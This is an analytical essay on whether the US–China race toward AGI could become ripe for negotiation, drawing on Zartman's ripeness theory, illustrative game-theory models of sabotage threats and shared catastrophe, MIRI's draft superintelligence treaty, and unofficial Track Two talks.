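The threshold for an attack is just as hard to set. Hendrycks and colleagues consider "AGI" too vague to guide policy and would rather track specific abilities, namely advanced hacking, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. But developers already use AI in their research, and no obvious line separates heavy use from full autonomy. Karl Mueller explains in the RAND volume that announcing a line may not help, because a rival can safely go right up to it, whereas a vaguer threat might keep the rival further away. Leaders also dislike binding themselves in advance, and have often failed to carry out such threats.

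Secrecy also makes sabotage less likely to ripen the conflict. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover. But a developer who does not know about the sabotage will blame the engineers and try again. The government behind the project learns nothing about its chances of winning, so it has no reason to feel stuck. If the saboteurs reveal themselves, the government learns that it can be stopped, but they risk retaliation. And once both sides expect sabotage, either may suspect the other whenever a training run fails.

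Better security could also undermine MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if developers learned to resist hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, which it considers dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, recognizes part of this difficulty because it also calls for companies to stop terrorists from stealing advanced models. It recommends security strong enough to stop well-financed terrorists but not the best efforts of the most capable states. A company seems unlikely to aim for that. AI that finds software flaws may also help defenders fix them.

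The threat would also not weigh equally on both sides. Mueller, drawing on *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), compares the side that is behind to a chess player who would gladly give up a rook to take a queen. If each country wrecked the other's best project, the leader would lose more, so the United States would have more to lose by accepting MAIM. It would also find it hard to make itself vulnerable, because its AI industry is large, has many spare parts and belongs mostly to private companies. China might not want to attack at all. Mueller thinks Beijing might be content to let the Americans succeed first, then copy the results and put them to better use. If the American government expected this, it would not feel that the two sides were deadlocked.

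Mueller and other RAND analysts have since proposed approaches that depend less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, which would discourage attacks without slowing American progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience probably makes war less likely, and few of the measures it requires would threaten anyone. But it also preserves the hope of winning that MAIM is meant to remove. A government may therefore have to choose between preventing an attack and ripening the conflict.

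### Why a decisive prize rewards haste

David Tan, a finance scholar, thinks no stalemate of this kind can form. In the Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), he argues that AGI would give the first country to obtain it such a large and lasting advantage that each side must hurry to keep the other from getting it. A nuclear power that holds its fire survives as long as its enemy also holds fire, but Tan argues that a country that waits in the AI race may lose its independence, so countries will launch systems they know are unsafe.

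Tan's reasoning is a particular problem for MAIM because a threat of sabotage gives a government a deadline. If Washington thought China would attack once an American project reached a certain point, it could abandon the project, but it could also hide it or try to finish before the saboteurs were ready. The Bosnian Serbs escalated in 1995 when they came to expect their position to worsen. China would have a similar reason to strike early if it thought American defences were about to improve.

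The strength of the incentive depends on whether winning the AI race would give a country a decisive advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that it would. He notes that the United States failed to impose its will on Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far stronger, and that its advantage over China is much smaller. James Fearon similarly argues that AI would not cancel nuclear deterrence, and adds that a country needs time to turn an idea for a weapon into a working one, which gives its rivals time to respond. Mateusz expects that a race without a decisive winner could end in a long stand-off like the Cold War. The two countries would then reach a stalemate without sabotage, but only after years of racing and with much more dangerous forces.

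Leaders who expect a decisive advantage will hurry even if Fearon is right, so Mueller advises the US government not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He concedes that officials have less influence over such beliefs than companies do, and that companies have good reasons to exaggerate when seeking investors.

### Adding a shared disaster to the decision rule

MAIM tries to change a leader's estimate of the chance of winning. Fear of an accident that would harm both countries works differently, and a small extension of the earlier decision rule shows how. It is again only an illustration with invented figures. Let q be the chance, in a leader's own estimate, that the race ends in a disaster that costs each side D. If there is no disaster, the leader wins V with probability p and otherwise loses L. Racing costs c in any case. It is then worth

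(1 − q)[pV − (1 − p)L] − qD − c.

Suppose that V and L are 100, c is 20, D is 1,000 and a settlement is worth 10. A leader who sees an 80 percent chance of winning and no chance of disaster values racing at 80 − 20 − 20 = 40, and so prefers it to the settlement. Each percentage point of q, the chance of disaster, lowers that value by 10.6, so the leader prefers the settlement once q passes about 2.8 percent. A credible threat of sabotage can have the same effect even if the leader sees no chance of disaster. If the threat cuts the chance of winning to 60 percent, racing is worth 60 − 40 − 20 = 0, which is less than the settlement.

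The two can also work together. The more a leader fears a disaster, the less a threat of sabotage has to achieve.

| Believed chance of disaster | Highest believed chance of winning at which the leader settles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 1% | about 70% |
| 2% | about 76% |
| 3% | about 81% |
| 5% | about 92% |
| 6.4% or more | even 100% |

Under this rule, unlike in Zartman's theory, a feared catastrophe can take the place of a stalemate. A leader who is fairly sure of winning may still want to settle because the prize is not worth the risk of the race. That choice depends heavily on D, how bad the leader thinks the disaster would be. If D is 300, the leader holds out until q, the chance of disaster, reaches about 8 percent. If D is 10,000, the leader settles at 0.3 percent. Two leaders who agree on the odds of an accident can therefore disagree about racing if one imagines a damaged power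 grid and the other imagines human extinction.

The leader must also expect the settlement to hold. If the rival secretly keeps racing and the danger stays the same, a leader who has stopped is sure to lose the race and may suffer the disaster as well. At a q of 5 percent, being cheated this way is worth −145, while racing alongside the rival is worth −13, so the leader should accept the settlement only if it has at least an 85 percent chance of holding. At a q of 10 percent, a 62 percent chance is enough. A more frightened leader will accept a less reliable deal, but even a badly frightened one needs some way to check on the rival.

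### When only one side is afraid

Suppose one leader puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent and the other at 1 percent, and both think they have an 80 percent chance of winning. Racing is worth −13 to the first and about 29 to the second. The first would accept the settlement, worth 10, but the second refuses it and races. The first then races too, because stopping alone is worth −145.

The worried leader could try to persuade the other that the danger is real, offer better terms, or threaten sabotage. If the worried side gives up 20 of the settlement's value, it is left with −10 and the other gets 30, so both now prefer settling. If the threat of sabotage lowers the confident leader's chance of winning from 80 to 70 percent, racing is worth slightly less than 10 and that leader accepts the original terms.

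In this kind of bargaining, the side that appears more worried makes larger concessions. A government may therefore play down a danger that it takes seriously in private.

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the formal model behind his Lowy article, develops the case of a rival who races regardless of what the other side does. Tan compares the payoff from deploying AGI first with the payoff from deploying it second. The expected harm from a disaster is the same in both, so it cancels out. In the example above, the worried leader gains 132 by racing instead of stopping alone. If the disaster becomes ten times worse, both options lose the same amount of value and the gain is still 132.

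In one example of Tan's model, the investment is 20, the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and the country that comes second gets nothing. Each side then deploys as soon as the prize exceeds about 22, however large the loss from a disaster would be. If that loss is 1,000, the prize would have to exceed 133 for deploying to be worthwhile in itself. Tan calls the range between the two figures the "suicide region", where each country deploys against its own interest because it expects the other to deploy. Doubling the loss raises the upper figure to 244 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so the region grows.

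A leader who trusts only the home country's developers has even more reason to hurry. If the leader thinks an American system has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster and a Chinese one 10 percent, getting there first lowers the risk by 8 percentage points. This reason grows stronger the more the leader fears AI. Bessent's case for keeping the American lead follows the same logic. Tan concludes that even a serious accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the rewards. The response to Mythos fits this prediction, since neither government slowed down, but one scare that caused no disaster is a weak test.

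Tan's result follows from the strong assumption that holding back does nothing to make the world safer. If a second racer makes both sides more careless, restraint lowers the risk even when the rival continues. With the figures used here, the worried leader should stop alone if joining the race would raise the chance of disaster from 5 percent to more than about 17.5 percent. Tan considers the possibility that neither side deploys only as the choice of an imaginary planner who cares about both.

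The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) restores that possibility. In its model, two countries each choose between a careful pace and a fast one, and both suffer a shared loss if either goes fast. If coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 20 percent chance of beating a fast one, each country can expect 60 when both are careful. A country that speeds up alone can expect 84 minus the shared loss. When that loss is 10, each country does better to speed up whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoners' dilemma. When it is 40, a country does better to be careful as long as the other is careful too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions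 for cooperation.

A threat of sabotage could have the same effect in the RAND model. If it raised the careful country's chance of beating a fast one to 40 percent, speeding up alone would be worth 68 minus the shared cost, and even a shared cost of 10 would make care worthwhile. But Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks and rewards in the same way, and acknowledge that different perceptions would change the result. As the example of the two leaders showed, one side's confidence can be enough to keep both racing.

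In the RAND model, a high shared cost leads to a coordination game rather than Zartman's game of chicken. Both sides would like to be careful together, but each will race if it expects the other to. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma for much the same reason. A government can gain by looking reckless in chicken, but in a trust dilemma it needs to show that it will keep its word, which is harder while it is preparing to sabotage the other side's laboratories. Abraham and colleagues think restraint would require ways for Washington and Beijing to share information and verify each other's commitments, which the two governments have hardly begun to build.

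## Draft treaties and unofficial talks before the parties are ready

Restraint in the AI race would require the United States and China to share information and check each other's promises, and the two governments have hardly started. Outside government, researchers have drafted a complete treaty on superintelligence, and American and Chinese experts have met privately for years. Ripeness theory holds that serious talks have to wait until both sides feel stuck and hurt. Crocker, who spent seven years preparing the Angola settlement, did not take this to mean that earlier work is pointless. Zartman quotes his view that a lack of ripeness "does not tell us to walk away and do nothing".

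### Ripening and positioning

Zartman recommends two kinds of work in an unripe conflict. One is ripening, which means making the parties see a stalemate or a way out sooner. The other is positioning, which Crocker practised in his early years in southern Africa.

Ripening starts with persuasion. If a deadlock already exists, a mediator can keep pointing out that the parties have no better alternative and that their present course is hurting them, as Henry Kissinger did when he negotiated Israel's withdrawals from Sinai in the 1970s. If there is no deadlock, the mediator has to change the situation. The United States armed Morocco in 1981 to keep it fighting, which helped produce a stalemate. Kissinger also used American aid to make the second Sinai agreement more attractive to the parties.

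Zartman's account of positioning combines Crocker's advice with research on the period before negotiations. The table pairs his main measures with possible counterparts in AI, which he did not propose.

| Zartman's measure | Possible counterpart in AI | What it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade the parties that they cannot win | Comparisons showing how small the gap between the two countries' models is | Stalemate |
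| Persuade them that continuing is costly | Safety tests that each country's own scientists can repeat | Stalemate |
| Restrict what a party can do | Chip controls, or a threat of sabotage | Stalemate |
| Offer fresh ideas and a few basic principles | Human control of nuclear weapons; draft agreements | Way out |
| Build bridges and become a channel | Unofficial meetings of experts | Way out |
| Identify the parties, and set aside issues they cannot resolve | Include AI companies; leave out chip controls | Way out |
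| Show that each side will repay concessions | Small mutual disclosures, such as notice of a large training run | Way out |
| Clarify the costs and risks of a settlement | Trial inspections that show what an inspector would learn | Way out |
| Secure support at home | Early briefings for legislators and company leaders | Ability to commit |

Outsiders can do much more to develop a way out than to bring about a stalemate. Nothing they publish will shorten the American lead, and the White House need not believe them when they say the lead won't last. In Pruitt's readiness theory, a party's readiness is its motivation multiplied by its optimism. Suppose a government scores 0.2 on both, so its readiness is 0.04. Years of unofficial talks might raise its optimism to 0.8, but its readiness would still be only 0.16. If a frightening accident then raised its motivation to 0.8 as well, its readiness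 would rise to 0.64. Without the talks, the same accident would have raised it only to 0.16. Such preparation shows few results until something else makes the parties want a deal, so it is hard to know in the meantime whether it is useful.

In his 2001 article, Zartman assigns this work to a third party, or to one side if it alone feels hurt. No third country can restrict both the United States and China, so the work is left to the more worried government and to private groups, which can only persuade.

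### A treaty written in advance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, believes that AI much more capable than people would probably destroy humanity if anyone built it with present methods. Its technical governance team published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

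The draft measures training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they take. New runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and developers could do smaller ones freely. MIRI's *Summary* adds that further training of an existing model would be limited to 10^23 operations. These limits are low compared with existing training runs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and by 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10^25.

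Inspectors would enforce the limits mainly by tracking chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them with machines that only ASML builds, so governments could track new chips from the factory. Intelligence agencies and police would look for chips already sold. Owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run on site, and a member could demand a short-notice inspection elsewhere. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against a facility that was building superintelligence.

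The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because better algorithms would let a cheat do more with the same chips. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, so a cheat with 16 of them, running at half that speed, would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations. But Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years of such progress, the same cheat could get the same result in under two months. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. This might be practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but it would be much more intrusive than counting chips.

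Scher and colleagues say that the political will for this agreement does not exist, but they think world leaders would find it if they understood the danger. Meanwhile, they suggest reaching the treaty in stages. In the first stage, the two governments would promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips within their own borders. In the second, they would open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after that. The incident channel that Trump and Xi approved in September 2026 belongs to the second stage.

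Such a document may provide only a limited way out. It shows that a settlement is technically conceivable, at least while frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips. But a party also has to believe that its rival wants to settle, and a text by American researchers is not evidence of Beijing's intentions. The terms may also look unfair to both sides. Each country could keep its existing models but train nothing stronger, which Beijing could see as another attempt to keep it in second place. The United States, meanwhile, would lose its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan.

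Zartman, following Crocker, advises keeping new ideas loose and not getting into details early. MIRI's draft treaty, which has fifteen articles, does the opposite. The 1963 test ban suggests that governments could still use part of the draft, because the governments that negotiated the ban set aside a complete ban and signed the part they could check without inspectors. If governments ever take up MIRI's draft, they will probably begin with the parts that require the least inspection. The details would be useful later, when someone has to decide what counts as a large training run.

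### Seven years of unofficial talks

Diplomats call official talks Track One, and meetings of experts and former officials Track Two. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks on AI and national security, which began in 2019, are an example of Track Two. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) is a conversation between two of the American participants, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, both of whom have worked in government. Edelman says the talks rest on mutual interest rather than trust. Experts can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap, and either government can disown the result.

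Edelman finds that both sides worry about terrorists or other private groups using AI to hack or to make biological weapons. He was struck to hear people in Beijing say that the technology is moving faster than their government can follow. According to Hass, several meetings seemed to achieve nothing before progress came suddenly.

Participants in unofficial talks describe shared concerns more often than agreements, and they seem to prefer it that way. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who attended several meetings in Shanghai and Beijing last summer, says people speak more candidly when they do not have to reach a public consensus, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told NPR that his Chinese counterparts now acknowledge that China is behind in some areas but consider AI too important not to discuss.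 This is some of the better evidence that Chinese concern is real, though people who attend such meetings are probably more open to agreement than those who stay away.

The clearest case of these contacts affecting official policy involves military channels, not AI. After China cut off several of these channels in 2022, American officials used Track Two meetings to test ideas about who might meet again and what they would discuss. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, says they took the results back into formal negotiations, and Biden and Xi agreed to restore the channels in 2023. Shanahan also says the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was "only possible" because of years of unofficial talks. He took part in such talks, so he may overrate them, and he does not explain why Beijing agreed when it did.

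No participant has publicly traced the 2026 AI dialogue to these meetings. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe their trip to Shanghai and Beijing about two weeks before the May summit. They spoke at two forums about the danger of people losing control of AI systems, and proposed watching for early signs of this as intelligence agencies watch for signs of an attack. They thought the private conversations were the most useful part of the trip. But while they were still in China, the Wall Street Journal confirmed that AI would be on the summit's agenda, so their trip cannot have put it there. They claim only to have done "quiet preparatory work".

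Unofficial talks also do not guarantee that official ones go well. Hass calls the 2024 meeting in Geneva "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had been meeting for about five years by then. Its members apparently understood each other better than the officials did but could not pass that understanding on. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who takes part in another such dialogue, told NPR that the meetings can prepare the ground and buy time but need support from both governments.

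In the South African and Northern Irish cases that Pruitt studied, the intermediaries were in touch with people close to the leaders, and the leaders used the intermediaries to learn whether the other side would make peace. An AI expert who returns from Beijing with a good impression has learned something about Chinese experts. Whether the White House can learn anything about Xi from that impression depends on who sent those experts, which outsiders seldom know.

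### Agreements that wait for a crisis

Scher and colleagues expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. Some researchers call this a risk awareness moment, after which some group, such as senior officials, is worried enough about extreme risks from AI to consider drastic measures. A 2023 forecast put the chance of serious US–China negotiations on a treaty to regulate AI training at about 40 percent, assuming that officials and the public in both countries had already had such a moment and that at least ten experienced specialists were working mainly on getting the agreement. The forecaster multiplied a 60 percent chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted by a 70 percent chance that they would then negotiate seriously with China. The forecaster estimated that a signed agreement would take about four years after the risk awareness moments, with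 a likely range of two to eight.

These numbers are one person's judgement. The forecaster started from five sets of comparable cases to estimate the four years, but found no good ones for the 40 percent. The chance of a treaty is lower than 40 percent, because it also depends on whether alarm spreads widely enough and whether the negotiations that follow finish before it is too late. If each of those has a 50 percent chance, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent. The forecaster also allowed that alarm in one country might be enough, because a worried government could offer the other something in return for joining.

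In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that governments will ever have good reasons to make such an agreement in advance. The United States builds most of the leading models and can regulate them itself, so it needs little from anyone else. Inspections would expose secrets that both powers guard. Governments also keep changing their minds about what AI is. The European Union's AI Act began as technical consumer regulation, then nearly failed when AI became politically important and heads of government reopened what their officials had settled. Leicht expects the same to happen several times in any slow negotiation on AI.

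He expects governments to agree only on narrow points, and only after something has gone wrong, such as a large cyberattack, a pathogen made with AI, or an arms race that becomes too great a burden for its leaders. Exhausted leaders would make the decisions at short notice, so he wants experts to do what ripeness theorists call positioning, by writing modest proposals now and keeping them "in the drawer". Each part should work without the others, so that a government can accept one and ignore the rest.

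The events of 2026 support much of this. Washington wanted a channel after Mythos showed what AI could do to computer security, and the channel covers one narrow problem. But Leicht's advice leaves out a necessary step, which is getting proposals to officials before a crisis. In September the negotiators announced a channel without rules and, according to a Chinese state-linked account, ran out of time for the details. Usable text would have helped then only if they had known about it and trusted whoever wrote it. Unofficial talks may be better at putting proposals in front of officials than at producing agreements of their own.

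### The case against arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think preparing for a treaty is worse than useless. Dodge studies arms control at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They argue that China favours agreements on AI because it is behind and plans to cheat. They expect American companies to obey a treaty because US courts would enforce it, and Chinese companies to continue as before. As precedents, they cite the Soviet record on arms control and Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about but did not punish. They also consider verification nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see.

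They would rather deny China chips, manufacturing equipment and skilled people, and build American AI as fast as possible. They think the West could keep its hold on these supplies for up to ten years with strict enforcement. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.

Their point about inspecting models is strong, and it explains why MIRI's draft relies on chips instead. They deny that anyone could monitor computing power either, but their preferred policy also depends on knowing where chips go. They describe three men in Singapore who allegedly misled suppliers about where servers with restricted chips were going, and eleven Chinese organisations that looked for such chips through cloud services. If the United States can't keep track of chips it sells, buyers will evade denial for the same reasons they would evade a treaty. They could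 answer that a seller can refuse to ship, while a treaty inspector needs permission to enter a Chinese data centre. That difference is real, but it shrinks as China makes more of its own chips, which denial encourages.

Their argument also concerns limits on AI, which most current proposals don't include. At a Brookings event in October, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, likewise rejected arms control as a model for now, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He thought the two sides see the risks too differently and lack the data such negotiations need, but he favoured talks on standards and principles. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on how to contain a model during testing and how to test one that behaves differently when it recognises a test. These exchanges wouldn't require either country to accept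 a limit, so neither would gain much by cheating.

Others want the two governments to get used to talking before an emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for this in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum based partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that a dialogue can last if its meetings are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides.

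Existing channels have a less encouraging record. War on the Rocks notes that Washington and Beijing have agreed on several crisis links, but that Beijing rarely uses them in a crisis. Regular meetings might help if Chinese officials stay silent because they do not know their counterparts, but would help less if the silence is deliberate, for instance because Beijing thinks uncertainty deters the United States. Stokes (2026) argues that talks on military AI are worthwhile for Washington even if China walks out, because other countries will see which side acted responsibly. That may be so, but Beijing can probably tell if Washington is talking to impress third countries.

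### Pain that arrives too late

In most of Zartman's cases the parties learned from losses that they could survive, as South Africa and Cuba did at Calueque. Scher and colleagues think governments may not be able to learn this way with AI. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits for proof may not have it until a system is already out of control. Even a lesser disaster could come too late for their plan, because once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as what they train next, which is much more intrusive. Meanwhile chips spread, and governments may start to build secret data centres.

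The seriousness of this objection depends on whether a survivable accident happens before an irreversible disaster. Suppose that each year there is a 20 percent chance of an accident alarming enough to make both governments negotiate, and a smaller chance of an irreversible disaster. The table shows the chance that they reach an agreement before the disaster if negotiations take four years after the accident, as in the 2023 forecast, or one year because the groundwork is ready. All the figures except the four years are invented.

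| Yearly chance of irreversible disaster | Agreement takes four years | Agreement takes one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 94% |
| 5% | 65% | 76% |
| 10% | 44% | 60% |

If the yearly danger is small, waiting for an accident adds little risk and preparation hardly matters. At 10 percent, preparation raises the chance of success by 16 percentage points, but even well-prepared governments fail two times in five, mostly because the disaster comes before any warning. People who disagree about whether to wait may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. The calculation also understates the risk of waiting, because it assumes that an alarming accident always leads to negotiations and that the yearly danger does not grow.

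The objection shows that waiting is dangerous, but it does not give anyone a way to make governments act sooner. The fact that a treaty would be easier to verify today than in 2030 will not make American leaders feel stuck. Fear of a disaster can partly substitute for a stalemate, as the decision rule in the previous section showed, but leaders have to believe in the danger before it happens. Mythos is an encouraging example, because its abilities frightened officials without any catastrophe and Washington proposed a channel within months. However, a channel is much less than a halt, and the most dangerous abilities may not show up as clearly in a test.

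### Pressure that backfires

If waiting is risky, a government might try to ripen the conflict through coercion, such as tighter chip controls or threats of sabotage. Both are likely to strengthen the resistance they are meant to overcome. American controls have already convinced Beijing that it needs its own chips, and Chinese observers now look for signs of containment in safety proposals too. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to state television, that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China's technology. A week later, American AI companies called for a global agreement to slow down the most advanced work, and NPR found that the call was poorly received in China. Neither the talks nor the companies' appeal involved a threat, but a country already under American restrictions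 can see even an American offer as pressure.

For this reason, Thorbecke wants to insulate the talks from the economic contest. That has not happened, because the September agreement came through the trade negotiators. Insulation also has a drawback, because AI alone might not have given Beijing the reasons to agree that trade did.

Pressure can also produce an agreement that makes things worse, as it may have done in Rwanda. Leicht fears something similar after an AI crisis. He cites Versailles as a warning, where angry politicians ignored their experts and imposed terms that he blames for the collapse of German democracy. Historians disagree about how much the treaty contributed to that collapse, but writing terms in a hurry is clearly risky. If a government forced a frightened rival to accept a freeze, the rival might sign and then secretly build a data centre some years later.

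Persuading a country's officials of shared dangers carries less of this risk, especially when the evidence comes from their own scientists. Chinese officials have more reason to believe a test that Shanghai AI Lab ran than a warning from an American company that wants to stay ahead. The exchanges Sheehan proposes would let each side produce its own evidence, and neither would lose much if the other stopped attending. They could also backfire, because a test that proves a model is dangerous also proves that it is powerful. Some Chinese technologists seem to have responded to Mythos mainly by wishing they had more computing power.
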